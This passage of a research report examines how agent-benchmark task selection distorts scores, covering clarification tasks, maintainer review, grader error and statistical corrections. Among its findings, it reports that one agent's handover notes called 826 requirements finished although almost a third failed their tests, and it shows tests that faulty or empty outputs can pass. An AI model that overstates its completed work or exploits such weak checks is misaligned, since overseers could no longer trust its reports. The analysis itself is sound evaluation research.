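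An altered task usually has one defect, which the researchers know about. A request that is infeasible from the start may have several, and the people involved may disagree about whether it is possible. For example, a customer might ask for a report that needs data the company never collected, on a deadline that has passed, for a purpose the company's privacy policy forbids. Agents might find this easier to refuse than a normal-looking task with one missing tool, because the signs are more obvious, or harder, because no single fact shows that it is infeasible. OSWorld's requests for imagined or discontinued features are closer to real infeasible requests, but 30 tasks are too few to show which is true.

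These studies also don't estimate what share of real requests are infeasible or need no change, and the ranking of agents can depend on that share. Gloaguen and colleagues cite research in which duplicates made up as many as 49% of bug reports. A duplicate can still require a code change if nobody has fixed the bug it describes, so that figure isn't an estimate of how many reports need no change.

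The larger recent studies tested the following models.

| Study | Models tested |
|---|---|
| Gloaguen and colleagues (already-fixed bugs) | Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.3 Codex, GPT-5.4 mini, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3.5-122B |
| Cheng and colleagues (removed tools) | GPT-5.5, GPT-OSS-120B, two DeepSeek V4 models, five Qwen3.5 models |
| Liu and colleagues (paired tasks) | 17 models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro |
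| Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues (planning puzzles) | GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite |
| Chen and colleagues (blocked tasks) | Mainly GPT-5.5 |

The most recent broad comparison, by Liu and colleagues, dates from July 2026. None of the five studies covers the leading models released since then, so the failure rates may have changed, and results from earlier generations don't clearly show in which direction. Liu and colleagues found that newer Claude and Gemini models abstained correctly more often than older ones, by 13 and 22 points respectively. Newer models in the GPT-5 and DeepSeek families got better at feasible tasks but worse at abstaining.

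## Unclear requests and results that tests cannot judge

Many ordinary requests have several acceptable results and don't specify which one the person wants. Others are clear, but the quality of the work depends on something a test can't easily check, such as whether the next programmer will understand the code. Benchmark makers usually leave out both kinds. When OpenAI reviewed SWE-bench, for example, it dropped every task whose request at least one reviewer found severely underspecified.

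A benchmark that requires clear requests leaves out work in which an agent must ask a question, gather requirements from several people or settle a conflict between them. Requiring an automatic check also excludes work whose value depends on its design, ease of maintenance, side effects or later consequences. Because the check is automatic, scores on the remaining tasks don't measure these qualities either.

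### Decisions that belong to the user

Some requests look complete until work begins. An agent planning a product launch may find that the venue is free on only two dates, so the client has to choose between them.

Chen and Chen (2026), in *JarvisBench*, searched existing benchmarks for work of this kind. They audited 69 agent benchmarks, read 12 of them task by task and collected 2,038 candidate tasks. They ended up with 45, of which 20 stand alone and 25 belong to ten projects shared by two or three agents. A task had to meet four conditions:

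- The first request gives the agent enough information to make real progress.
- An important decision becomes concrete only after the agent has examined the files or produced something.
- The decision belongs to the user, as a preference or a permission does, and is not a fact the agent could look up.
- One short answer from the user can substantially improve the result.

Chen and Chen rejected tasks that merely left an obvious detail out of the request, needed constant conversation, or depended on a missing tool. They adapted every task they kept by moving the user's private information into a fixed profile. A language model plays the user and answers from that profile. The 45 tasks are 2.2% of the candidates, but this percentage doesn't estimate how often agents need a user's decision, because they used the catalogue only to find tasks.

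In one version of the experiment, the user makes the request and then can't be reached, so the agent has to guess. In the other, a second model called Jarvis watches the agent work. Jarvis can pause the agent, ask the user a question and pass on the answer, but it can't use the agent's tools or do the task itself. The table shows average scores out of 100 on the 20 stand-alone tasks, with GPT-5.6 Sol as Jarvis.

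| Agent | Guessing | With questions to the user | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 59.0 | 83.1 | 0.70 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 58.1 | 77.7 | 0.75 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 57.2 | 62.1 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5.5 | 55.1 | 67.1 | 0.60 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 51.6 | 76.3 | 0.85 |
| GLM 5.2 | 51.0 | 75.6 | 0.85 |

When the six agents had to guess, they scored within 8 points of each other. When they got answers from the user, the spread grew to 21 points and the order changed, with GPT-5.6 Sol falling from third place to last. With only 20 tasks, some of this reshuffling may be luck, but a benchmark of clear requests could not reveal this kind of change.

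Every task contains a decision for the user, so an average of fewer than one question per task means Jarvis missed some of these decisions. At 0.70 questions per task, Jarvis asked nothing in at least 6 of the 20 tasks. Asking more questions did not always lead to a better result. When GPT-OSS-120B took over as Jarvis for Claude Opus 4.8, it asked 0.85 questions per task but raised the score by only 12.3 points, about half the gain from GPT-5.6 Sol, which asked fewer questions.

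The average gain would be much smaller across ordinary work, because Chen and Chen chose tasks where an answer would help. If one request in ten were like these, a 24-point gain on those requests would raise the overall average by 2.4 points. The study also doesn't show whether the agents would have asked for help on their own, since nobody was available to answer when they worked alone.

### Requirements held by colleagues

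In a company, the missing information may be spread among several people. *SWE-CoWork* (Xuan, 2026) describes 101 software assignments, each in a different real project. The agent works in a simulated firm with 26 colleagues. It receives a brief handover note and has to find the requirements in conversations and workplace records, some of which conflict. Hidden tests then check the code.

Cornelißen (2026), in *Coding-Agenten scheitern an Rückfragen im Team*, a German article on the benchmark, gives figures for the size of the assignments. The handover note averages a little over 200 words, and on average six colleagues hold the important requirements for an assignment. The agent has eight hours. The reference solutions add nearly 3,000 lines of code on average, while the median fix in SWE-bench changes about 15.

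GPT-6 Astra passed 62.9% of the fail-to-pass tests but completed only 8 of the 101 assignments, because completion requires passing every test. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 63.8% and completed 7. None of the other nine models completed more than one assignment.

Unclear requests alone don't seem to explain the agent's failures. When Xuan tested GPT-6 Astra with all the requirements written out in advance, its share of passed tests rose by about 16 percentage points, to nearly 79%, but it completed no more assignments than before. That is surprising because, if an assignment consisted of six independent requirements, raising the chance of meeting each from 63% to 79% would raise the share of completed assignments from about 6% to about 24%. The lack of improvement suggests that nearly every assignment contained something the agent couldn't get right even with the specification. This may be due to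 the size of the assignments or to overly strict tests, since one such test can block a whole assignment.

Unclear requests in this experiment therefore lowered the score by 16 points if partial work counts, but did not lower it if only complete assignments count. Most of the difference between SWE-CoWork's completion rates and the high scores on SWE-bench Verified must have other causes.

Claude Opus 5.5 sent an average of 93% of its first questions to the right colleague but obtained only 64% of the requirements that colleagues held. In 153 of the 450 cases where a colleague asked it to wait, it never followed up. Cornelißen reports that in 56% of the failed tests that the researchers could trace to a requirement, the agent knew what was wanted but failed to implement it correctly. In its handover notes, Claude Opus 5.5 reported 826 requirements as finished, but 255 of them, almost a third,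 failed their tests.

Agents can do much better in a simulated company with different work. *ORGWorld* (Wong, 2026) tested 18 models on 56 simulated workdays, each with 15 colleagues and a project that the agent could not finish without them. A day counted as solved only if the agent met every responsibility and took no prohibited action. Claude Fable 5.2 solved 69.6% of the days, but 13 of the models solved fewer than 20%. The two benchmarks differ in too many ways to tell whether ORGWorld's work is easier or its best model is better at working with people.

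In all of these tasks, as in the clear ones, the benchmark's makers know what the right result is. Somebody in the simulation has the missing information or can supply it. ORGWorld includes a check that each day can be solved. *AutoBuddy* (2026), another simulated workplace, computes the right outcome from the rules that govern each event. In one example, three AI training runs finish, and the lab allows comparisons only between runs that used the same data. The agent has to discover this rule, but the rule is unambiguous.

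Real colleagues who are asked to clarify a request may have no answer. A client may not know what they want until they see a draft, or two managers may want incompatible things with nobody willing to decide between them. Chen and Chen's fourth condition excludes such cases because no short answer from the user would resolve them. These benchmarks bring back the work of finding out what the user wants, but they largely leave out cases where that has yet to be decided.

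### What the work requires and what the score checks

Even when a request is clear, the verifier may check only part of it. *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work* (Hua, Na and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the required work product (what the next person or system needs from the work) from the evaluated result (the part that the score covers). It compares the two for one task from each of three benchmarks.

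| Task | Required work product | What the score checks | What it leaves unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|
| APEX-SWE: upload a list of users | A working script and an uploaded copy of the supplied list | The script runs and puts a non-empty file of the right format in the right place | Whether the uploaded users match the list |
| OfficeQA Pro: compare US defense spending in two years, adjusted for inflation | A number calculated from the right government bulletins and price index | The final number | The monthly totals and sources behind it |
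| GDPval: build a tool for assessing the risk of grant applicants | A tool that works for every type of applicant | Experts compare it with a professional's version, and a public rubric checks format, topics and citations | The rubric doesn't check that it suits every type of applicant |

Some omissions are more serious than others. If the task or the benchmark's stated claims require a property that the score doesn't measure, Hua and colleagues call the omission an evaluation gap. If the property matters only in the wider job, they call it a scope boundary. For instance, a real grant office would need somebody to approve the risk tool and file a record of the approval, but the GDPval task doesn't require this, and GDPval isn't presented as a test of it. The score remains valid for GDPval's stated claims, but it doesn't measure whether an agent can run the grant office's whole process.

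Hua and colleagues showed the gap in the APEX-SWE task by writing three faulty scripts. One uploaded five invented users, another uploaded only the first row of the list, and the third scrambled every email address. All three passed the six tests. The scripts failed one additional check, which compared the upload with the supplied list, and the reference solution passed it.

They then read the tests for all 25 public tasks in the same part of APEX-SWE. In 13, a script could alter information from the source and still pass. Most of these 13 tasks produce many records, while the tasks with complete checks mostly produce a single record or value. In one extreme case, a script passes all 14 tests by uploading an empty table and reporting that it archived no tickets, without ever contacting the customer-support system.

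The audit shows what faulty work the tests would accept, but not how often agents submit it. Hua and colleagues ran faulty scripts for only two of the 13 tasks and judged the other 11 by reading the test code. Two of the researchers initially disagreed about 4 of the 25 tasks, though a third later agreed with all the settled verdicts. The tests' faults are among the easiest to repair, because a program can compare two lists of users, whereas judging whether the uploading script is well designed is harder.

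### Whether maintainers would accept the code

Maintainers of software projects routinely make such judgments when they decide whether to merge a change. In August 2025, METR, a research organization that measures the abilities of AI agents, compared test results with the standard for merging on 18 issues from two mature open-source projects. The issues had taken human developers an average of 1.3 hours each. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted them without seeing the tests, and 38% of its attempts passed the tests.

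METR's staff then reviewed 15 attempts by hand and found none that a project could merge without changes. Four of the 15 had passed the tests, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had problems with documentation. METR roughly estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix an attempt that had passed, about a third of the time the original work had taken. The sample was small, the reviewers were not the projects' maintainers, and the model is now old. METR also noted that choosing issues whose developers had written tests introduced a selection effect.

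The follow-up, METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), had a much stronger design. Four active maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 changes that five AI models had written for 95 tasks, along with 47 of the original human changes, which their projects had already merged. METR did not tell them whether a person or a model had written each change.

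The maintainers accepted only 68% of these human changes. METR took this as the highest rate an agent could be expected to reach and divided the agents' acceptance rates by it, so a raw rate of 34% became 50%. After this adjustment, the agents' acceptance rates were on average 24 percentage points lower than their test scores, compared with 35 points without it. Some of the rejected changes did not fix the problem or broke other code, but many worked and fell short on code quality.

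METR didn't conclude that the agents were incapable of writing acceptable code. Each agent had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human developer usually revises a change after review. Better instructions might also have prevented many of the faults. However, METR made acceptance easier by telling the maintainers to ignore missing tests. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and later models may do better. There is only weak evidence that acceptance rates rose more slowly than test scores. The difference seemed to be about 10 points a year, but it largely disappeared when METR considered only the models that had been the best at their release.

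The size of the gap also depends on how success is defined. METR asked the maintainers how far along each change was toward being ready to merge. When it counted a change as successful if they rated it more than 80% of the way there, the unadjusted gap shrank from 35 points to 24. A company that has an engineer finish the agent's work might reasonably prefer this easier standard.

METR found little sign of the opposite error, in which tests reject valid changes. Maintainers reviewed a few changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found a valid change for only one of those issues. OpenAI's audit, by contrast, found serious faults in 59% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks that o3 could not solve consistently. METR's sample is small, so the true rate could be several times higher. The two groups of reviewers also answered different questions, since a maintainer may reject a change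 that doesn't suit the project even if OpenAI's engineers would consider it a fair reading of the ticket.

Both METR studies examine tasks that have tests and show what those tests miss. They don't show how agents perform on work that benchmarks exclude because nobody could write a test for it, such as choosing how to divide a program into parts. If agents often fall short on the untested qualities of included tasks, they may also fall short on the excluded work, but that is an extrapolation.

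### Consequences after the tests have passed

Poor design often does no harm until somebody has to change the code, so a benchmark that ends each task when the tests pass will not record that harm. *SlopCodeBench* (2026) has agents extend their own earlier code over a series of tasks. Besides running tests, it measures how far the code's structure erodes and how wordy the code becomes, and it found that quality problems accumulated over the series. These measurements are automatic, so some aspects of maintainability can be scored without human reviewers. However, they are only signs of how hard the code will be to maintain, since a long program may be easier to understand than a short one.

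An agent can also write sound code that nobody needs. In one task from *sudo L7* (2026), which checks whether coding agents show the judgment of senior engineers, Claude Opus 5.5 built a system for splitting donations and wrote 267 tests, all of which passed. The program already had this feature, so the right response was to point to it and ask what the user needed. A company that accepted the work would have two systems to maintain, and no test of the new one could reveal the mistake. The best model in the comparison, Claude Fable 5.2, passed 52.2% of its attempts.

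### The problem of noisy grades

The usual objection to including such work is that it makes scores unreliable. If a request is ambiguous, an agent may pass because it guesses correctly what the grader prefers. If reviewers judge the result, the score depends partly on who they are. METR's results support this concern, because maintainers rejected nearly a third of the changes that their own projects had once accepted. An evaluator who wants to know which of two similar agents is better has good reason to prefer tests that give the same result every time.

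Random errors in grading are easier to deal with than missing qualities, though, provided somebody measures them. Let t be the share of an agent's work that is truly acceptable. Suppose reviewers accept good work with probability s and bad work with probability f. The share they accept is then

a = st + f(1 − t), so t = (a − f)/(s − f).

METR's adjustment assumes that reviewers accept 68% of good changes (s) and no bad ones (f = 0). If they also accepted 10% of bad changes, a raw acceptance rate of 34% would mean that 41% of the changes were good, rather than 50%. METR's check of changes that had failed the tests suggests that f is low for obviously bad work, but it provides little evidence about subtler faults. The 68% is also uncertain because it comes from 47 changes. Its margin of error of about 13 points would alone put the adjusted figure anywhere from 42% to 62%.

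Noise shrinks the gap between two agents' acceptance rates to s − f times its true size, so an evaluator needs roughly 1/(s − f)² times as many tasks to detect the same true difference. With s at 68% and f at 10%, that is about three times as many, which is expensive but feasible.

Language models are cheaper reviewers, but some are barely better than chance. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) reports error rates for ten models that judged correct and incorrect work. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, yet it accepted 77.0% of the wrong work and rejected 7.8% of the correct work. With the resulting s − f of 0.15, an evaluator relying on it would need more than 40 times as many tasks. GPT-6 Astra was much stricter, accepting 40.4% of the wrong work and rejecting 58.4% of the correct work, but its s − f was only 0.01. These rates depend on how subtle the errors are, and the models might do better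 on other work. An evaluator who replaces maintainers with a model should first measure both rates on work already known to be correct or incorrect.

Repeated blind review can improve human judgments. In METR's study, a single maintainer judged each change. If three reviewers with the same error rates judged each change independently and the majority decided, they would accept 76% of good changes and 3% of bad ones. The difference between these rates, s − f, would rise from 0.58 to 0.73. Reviewers who share a preference are not independent, so adding more would help less. Some shared preferences may not be errors, since whether a change is acceptable depends partly on the project's conventions.

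Unclear requests need a different remedy, because the main risk is that agents receive different information. A simulated user can give every agent the same facts, as Chen and Chen's fixed profiles do. This makes the comparison fairer, but the results depend on how realistic the simulation is. One language model, GPT-5.6 Terra, plays all the colleagues in SWE-CoWork, and Cornelißen points out that the research doesn't examine whether real colleagues would answer differently. *UserSWE* (2026), a benchmark with simulated users, cites a paper whose title calls simulated users "unreliable proxies for human users". *SWE-WhatIf* (2026) tries to make its simulated users more realistic by basing them on recorded sessions with real users.

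Verifiers can also accept more than one outcome. Chen and Chen wrote examples of fully and partly successful results for each task, to check that the grader rewarded the right decision however the agent worded it. *PersonaCodeBench* (2026) makes the right outcome depend on the user. It pairs coding tasks with simulated people, and an agent succeeds only if its code passes the tests and the simulated person accepts it. GPT-6 Astra scored highest, at 48%. The benchmark counts technical failures in the evaluation as zeros, so its scores somewhat understate what agents can do.

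A detailed rubric is another way to grade work that has no single right answer, but somebody has to decide what counts as a pass. *EverydayBench* (2026), which covers tasks such as comparing products and making plans, requires an overall score of at least 85% and at least 3 points on every part of the rubric. Only 32.3% of 1,771 attempts passed, although average quality scores could be high. An agent that does most of each task well but neglects one part would have a good average score and still fail nearly every time. Whether the average or the pass rate matters more depends on whether somebody will check and finish the work.

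## What can be inferred about the work that benchmarks leave out

Researchers have put some excluded tasks back into benchmarks, but nobody has run agents on most of the work that the filters remove. To draw conclusions about that work, an evaluator can start by identifying which kinds are missing.

### Benchmark tasks compared with US jobs

In *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026) compared 43 agent benchmarks (72,342 tasks) with the US labor market. They used O*NET, a government database that groups 1,016 occupations into 23 job families and lists the activities each occupation involves. They used OpenAI's GPT-5 to identify every field of work and skill involved in the tasks, based on the tasks' instructions.

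To save money, the researchers had GPT-5 map only 10,288 of the 72,342 tasks. They drew tasks from the larger benchmarks in batches of five and stopped when further batches added few new kinds of work. This keeps a few huge benchmarks from dominating the results. Three benchmarks supply 68% of all the tasks but only 14% of the mapped ones.

GPT-5 found a valid field for 91.2% of the tasks and a valid skill for 95.5%. The paper gives two different accounts of the human check of these labels. In the main text, two people checked 90 tasks, with agreement of 90.9% on fields and 89.3% on skills. In an appendix, three graduate students checked 20 tasks from each benchmark, with agreement of 92% on fields and 93% on skills. In both accounts the error rate is roughly 10%, which is low enough to trust the broad pattern but too high to trust the smallest shares.

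Benchmark tasks are heavily concentrated in computing and mathematics, a field with 7.6% of US employment. Management accounts for 1.4% of the mapped examples, architecture and engineering for 0.7%, and law for 0.3%. A language model that sorted the activities in each field classed 88% of management work and about 70% of the work in the other two as digital, so physical work does not explain their small shares.

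The percentages refer to 19,179 examples, almost twice the number of tasks that GPT-5 mapped. The larger number probably counts a task once for each field it belongs to, since 77.1% of the tasks belong to more than one. Law would then have about 58 entries, so a modest number of wrong labels could halve or double its share. Across all the benchmarks, the tasks cover 56.5% of the fields, which matches 13 of the 23 job families and would leave ten with no tasks.

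Benchmarks also cover skills unevenly. Many tasks involve getting information or working with computers, which make up 3.1% and 2.4% of employment when weighted by their importance in each job. Few tasks involve dealing with other people, although most jobs require it.

Wang and colleagues attribute the pattern to benchmark makers favoring convenient fields, where instructions are clear and results are easy to verify. This explanation is consistent with the filters, but the mapping does not test it. Benchmark makers are often computer scientists, and they may instead be writing tasks about the work they know.

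Employment figures are also an imperfect standard for a benchmark. They count workers rather than the tasks people would delegate to an agent, and a programmer may delegate fifty tasks a week while a manager delegates two. They also don't measure how often each task comes up within a job, how long it takes or how much damage a mistake would do. The researchers also weighted fields by total pay, which partly reflects economic value, but a lawyer's salary doesn't measure the value of any particular task. A benchmark for the people who use agents today could reasonably have far more than 7.6% of its tasks in computing.

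### Reweighting scores to match the work

An evaluator who knows the mix of work in the target population can adjust a score to fit it. The method divides the tasks into groups, called strata, such as occupations. If W_h is stratum h's share of the target population and ȳ_h is the agent's average score on the benchmark's tasks in that stratum, the reweighted score is

W₁ȳ₁ + W₂ȳ₂ + … + W_Hȳ_H.

Results from Milletarì and Kundu show how much the weights can matter. They compared Qwen-3.8-27b, an open model, before and after extra training, on a benchmark with about 100 tasks in each of five kinds of business work.

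| Kind of work | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Booking | 53.4% | 62.7% |
| Auto insurance | 47.9% | 56.5% |
| Consulting services | 45.7% | 54.5% |
| Retail | 64.0% | 67.9% |
| Banking support | 47.9% | 62.4% |

With equal weights, training raised the score from 51.8% to 60.8%, a gain of 9 points. For a shop whose requests are 90% retail and 10% booking, the score rose about half as much, from 62.9% to 67.4%. For a bank that needs only banking support, the gain would be 14.5 points.

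Reweighting also makes the result less precise. The standard error of the trained model's score is about 1.7 points with equal weights and 3.8 points with the shop's weights, because the shop's result depends almost entirely on the 98 retail tasks. With only 58 law tasks, an agent's score would have a margin of error of about 13 points even if those tasks were a random sample of legal work.

Weighting cannot correct for a stratum that has no tasks, because there is no mean score ȳ_h to multiply. The evaluator has to either leave the stratum out, which changes the target population, or substitute a score from a different kind of work.

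Reweighting by occupation also fails to correct for selection within each occupation. Suppose that in every occupation an agent completes 80% of the tasks that would qualify for a benchmark and 50% of all tasks. The reweighted score is then 80% whatever weights the evaluator chooses. In the earlier notation for selection error, the remaining error after reweighting is the sum of W_h(1 − π_h)(μ₁_h − μ₀_h) over the strata. Adding legal tasks to a benchmark would fix the shortage of legal work, but if every new task came with a known answer, evaluators could still infer little from the score about legal questions without known answers.

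In *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift*, Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2026) study the same weakness in methods that adjust a language model's test results to a new population of texts. These methods correct only for differences that the evaluator can measure from the text, so the adjusted estimate can be too optimistic when the populations also differ in something else, such as who wrote the texts. For agent tasks, whether anyone has solved the problem is often such a difference, since two tickets can read alike when only one has a fix.

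### Weighting each task by its chance of inclusion

Survey statisticians have a more general method, the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, which gives each sampled item its own weight. If task i had probability pᵢ of being included and the agent scored yᵢ on it, the estimated total score for the population is the sum of yᵢ/pᵢ over the sampled tasks. A task with a 1 in 20 chance of inclusion therefore counts as 20 tasks.

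The company from the earlier examples has 400 requests that would qualify for a benchmark and 600 that would not. Suppose it samples the first group with probability 0.1 and the second with probability 0.05, which gives 40 and 30 requests. The agent completes 32 of the 40 and 9 of the 30, so its unweighted score is 41 out of 70, or 59%. The weighted total is 32/0.1 + 9/0.05, or 500 of the 1,000 requests, which matches the agent's true success rate of 50%.

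The method works because a task's chance of appearing cancels the weight it gets when it does appear. On average, the task contributes pᵢ × yᵢ/pᵢ, which is yᵢ. If pᵢ is zero, the task never appears and contributes nothing, whatever the agent would have scored on it. Aronow and Samii note in *Variance estimation for the Horvitz-Thompson estimator* that an unbiased estimate of the total is impossible unless every unit has a known, nonzero chance of inclusion.

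Some benchmark filters meet the condition, at least roughly. When an agent gets one attempt to install a project and fails through bad luck, the project still had some chance of being included, and repeated attempts could measure that chance. A filter that drops tasks a model solves in three out of three runs also leaves nearly every task some chance of inclusion. However, the weights can become very large. A task that the model solves 99% of the time has about a 3% chance of staying in, so each such task that remains would have to be counted about 34 times.

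Rules that require a merged fix, a changed test file or a working reference solution give some tasks, such as tickets the maintainers declined, no chance of being selected. If the company sampled only from its 400 eligible requests, the weighted total would be about 320 successes. Dividing by all 1,000 requests gives 32%, which counts every excluded request as a failure. Dividing by the 400 eligible requests gives 80%, which assumes the excluded requests would have gone equally well. The sample includes no excluded requests, so it provides no evidence for choosing between the two figures.

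### The range that the data allow

An evaluator can still calculate the lowest and highest values that fit the data. The agent's mean score on the excluded tasks, μ₀, must be between 0 and 1. With an eligible share of π and a mean score of μ₁ on the eligible tasks, the population mean is therefore between

πμ₁ and πμ₁ + (1 − π).

Suppose an agent scores 80% on SWE-bench Verified, and the target population is the original SWE-bench, of which 31.7% passed OpenAI's review. The lower limit on the agent's score for the original is 0.317 × 0.80, or about 25%, if it fails every task left out. The upper limit is 68.3 points higher, at about 94%, if it solves them all. The width of the range is always 1 − π, the share of tasks left out.

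GPT-4o's published scores allow a rare check of such a range against a known result. Its 33.2% on SWE-bench Verified is consistent with any score from 11% to 79% on the original benchmark. Its actual score was 16%, close to the bottom of the range.

The range is too wide to be useful if the benchmark covers very little of the target population. SWE-bench's tasks are about 2.5% of the pull requests in its 12 projects. If the target were all of those pull requests, an agent that scored 80% on the benchmark could have a success rate anywhere from 2% to 99.5% on all of them. The range is also wide for comparisons between agents. If one agent leads another by 5 points on the 31.7% of tasks that passed the review, it could lead by as much as 70 points on the full set of tasks or trail by as much as 67.

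Economists call this partial identification, meaning that the data narrow down an answer without settling it. According to *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), the statistician William Cochran used such worst-case limits for surveys with missing data in 1953 but abandoned them because they were often very wide. The economist Charles Manski took them up again in 1990. *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data* (2026) explains that no valid method can narrow these limits without extra information or assumptions.

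Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, distinguishes this kind of uncertainty from the statistical kind, which shrinks as a sample grows. A simulation by Milletarì and Kundu shows how easily people can confuse the two. An imaginary agent made 20 attempts at each of 20 tasks of varying difficulty and passed 48% of the attempts. Treating the 400 attempts as 400 separate tasks gives a standard error of 2.5 points, but the correct figure is 7.3 points because the agent attempted only 20 tasks. Increasing the attempts to 100 per task shrinks the first figure further but barely changes the correct one.

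Even the standard error of 7.3 points assumes that the 20 tasks are independent draws from the population of interest. If they all passed a filter, it measures only the uncertainty about μ₁. The company could learn μ₁ almost exactly by running its agent thousands of times on all 400 eligible requests, but the agent's success rate on all 1,000 requests could still be anywhere from 32% to 92%.

### Assumptions that narrow the range

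Extra assumptions can make the range more useful. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020), a survey of these methods, recommends adding assumptions one at a time and reporting how much each narrows the range. The table does this for the agent that scores 80% on the 31.7% of tasks that passed the review.

| What the evaluator assumes or measures | Population mean |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the excluded tasks | 25% to 94% |
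| The agent does no better on excluded tasks than on included ones | 25% to 80% |
| Its scores on the two groups differ by at most 20 points | 66% to 94% |
| Both of these assumptions | 66% to 80% |
| Its scores on the two groups are equal | 80% |
| It solves 20 of 100 randomly chosen excluded tasks | 34% to 44% |

It is reasonable to assume that an agent does no better on the tasks OpenAI's review removed than on those it kept, since GPT-4o solved about 8% of the removed tasks and a third of the others. The same assumption would be wrong for a filter that removes easy tasks, such as the one SWE-Serve's makers used to reject 28 candidates that agents solved too often. When several filters act on the same tasks, an evaluator may not know whether agents would do better or worse on the excluded tasks overall.

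A limit on the difference between the two groups is harder to defend. Lin and colleagues suggest judging how strong an unmeasured influence could be by comparing it with the measured ones. If an agent's scores on short and long tasks differ by 20 points, an evaluator might guess that its scores on tasks with and without a known solution differ by a similar amount, but nothing guarantees this.

Another way to limit the difference is to assume that similar tasks have similar results. *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap* (2023) considers this assumption for cases that had no chance of being sampled. It would be plausible for a bug fix that missed the benchmark only because the developer forgot to mention the ticket number. It would be much less plausible for a request that the maintainers declined, since the benchmark may not include any similar task.

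The last row of the table needs no assumption about how the groups compare. If the agent solves 20 of a random sample of 100 excluded tasks, its success rate on all excluded tasks is between about 12% and 28%. The range for the population is then ten points wide, which rules out the three rows above. The evaluator would need a way to grade the 100 tasks, and the lack of one may be why they were excluded, but even a small sample is far more informative than a plausible guess.

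Manski uses the term "wishful extrapolation" for extending a result using untenable assumptions. If a company treats an agent's benchmark score as the share of its own tickets the agent could handle, it is making the assumption in the fifth row, usually without realizing it.

### How one selection step changed ImageNet scores

That assumption can fail even when the included and excluded items look much alike. ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, was for years the main test of image-recognition models. Its makers found candidate photos online, mostly on the photo-sharing site Flickr. They asked paid workers to select the photos that showed a given object, such as a throne, and kept those that most workers selected.

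In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new test set by following the process used to build ImageNet's original test set as closely as they could. Models' accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new set. The best model on the original set fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, although the models' ranking hardly changed.

The researchers then made three test sets from the same candidate photos, changing only how they used the workers' selections. They reviewed all three by hand to remove wrong labels.

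| Rule for choosing photos | Average share of workers who selected each photo | Average change in accuracy from the original test |
|---|---|---|
| Match the original set's selection rates | 73% | −11.8 points |
| At least 70% of workers selected the photo | 85% | −3.2 points |
| The photos that workers selected most often | 93% | +2.1 points |

The choice of rule for selecting photos changed accuracy by about 14 points, as much as the spread between nearly all the neural networks tested, which represented years of progress. Photos that people readily agreed on were also easier for the models. Benchmark makers who keep only requests that every reviewer finds clear may likewise be selecting easier tasks.

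The first rule was supposed to make the new set as easy as the original, so the 11.8-point drop was puzzling. In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) traced most of the drop to chance errors in the measured selection rates, which were noisy because only about ten workers had judged each photo. The researchers compare this to matching a pile of fair coins to a pile of rigged coins that always land heads. If someone flips every coin ten times, a few fair coins will land heads every time and appear to match the rigged ones, but they will land tails half the time in later flips.

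The photos from Flickr were generally less clear than those in ImageNet, so a high measured rate for a new photo was more likely to be due to luck. When Engstrom and colleagues had 40 workers judge each photo, the average selection rate was 85.2% for the original set and 80.7% for the new one. After they corrected for this difference and the remaining noise, only 3.6 points (±1.5) of an average drop of 11.7 points were unexplained.

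Benchmark makers could easily repeat this mistake with agent tasks. If they replace old tasks with new ones that a model solved equally often in three runs, but draw the new ones from a harder source, more of the new tasks will have matched only because the model got lucky. Later scores will then drop even if agents have not become worse.

The ImageNet results don't show how large the selection error is for agents. Every photo had a correct label, and the three selection rules differed only in how obvious that label had to be. The tasks that agent benchmarks leave out often differ more fundamentally from the included ones, because they may have no known answer.

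### Modeling the selection itself

A more ambitious approach is to model why tasks enter a benchmark and use the model to correct the score. The economist James Heckman developed a well-known method of this kind in the 1970s to study wages, which researchers can observe only for people who have jobs. Applied to a benchmark with numerical scores, it would use two equations:

task i enters the benchmark if a·zᵢ + uᵢ > 0

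the agent's score on task i = b·xᵢ + eᵢ

The evaluator can record the features zᵢ and xᵢ, such as the length of the ticket. The terms uᵢ and eᵢ stand for everything else that affects inclusion and the score. For example, a developer is more likely to fix a bug with an obvious cause, and an agent is more likely to succeed on it, so uᵢ and eᵢ tend to be high together.

Heckman's method assumes that u and e follow a joint normal distribution, with u scaled to a standard deviation of 1. The average of e among included tasks with features z is then

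rσφ(a·z)/Φ(a·z),

where r is the correlation between u and e, σ is the standard deviation of e, and φ and Φ are the density and cumulative probability of the standard normal distribution. If r is positive, the included tasks are easier than their recorded features suggest, and the model subtracts the difference. Pass-or-fail scores need a variant of the second equation, but the idea is the same.

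To use the method, an evaluator would need the recorded features of rejected candidate tasks, which benchmark makers rarely publish. The evaluator would also need a variable that affects whether a task enters the benchmark but is otherwise unrelated to the agent's score. Without such a variable, the correction depends almost entirely on the assumed shape of the distribution.

It is hard to find a feature that affects whether a task is selected but not how difficult it is for an agent. Some benchmarks accept only certain licences, and a licence doesn't make a bug harder to fix, but it could affect how well an agent knows the project, because AI companies may avoid training on code with strong copyleft licences. Whether a developer remembered to name the ticket may also be related to difficulty. Studies of older projects found that experienced developers' fixes were more likely to have a link,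 and those developers may also get the harder bugs.

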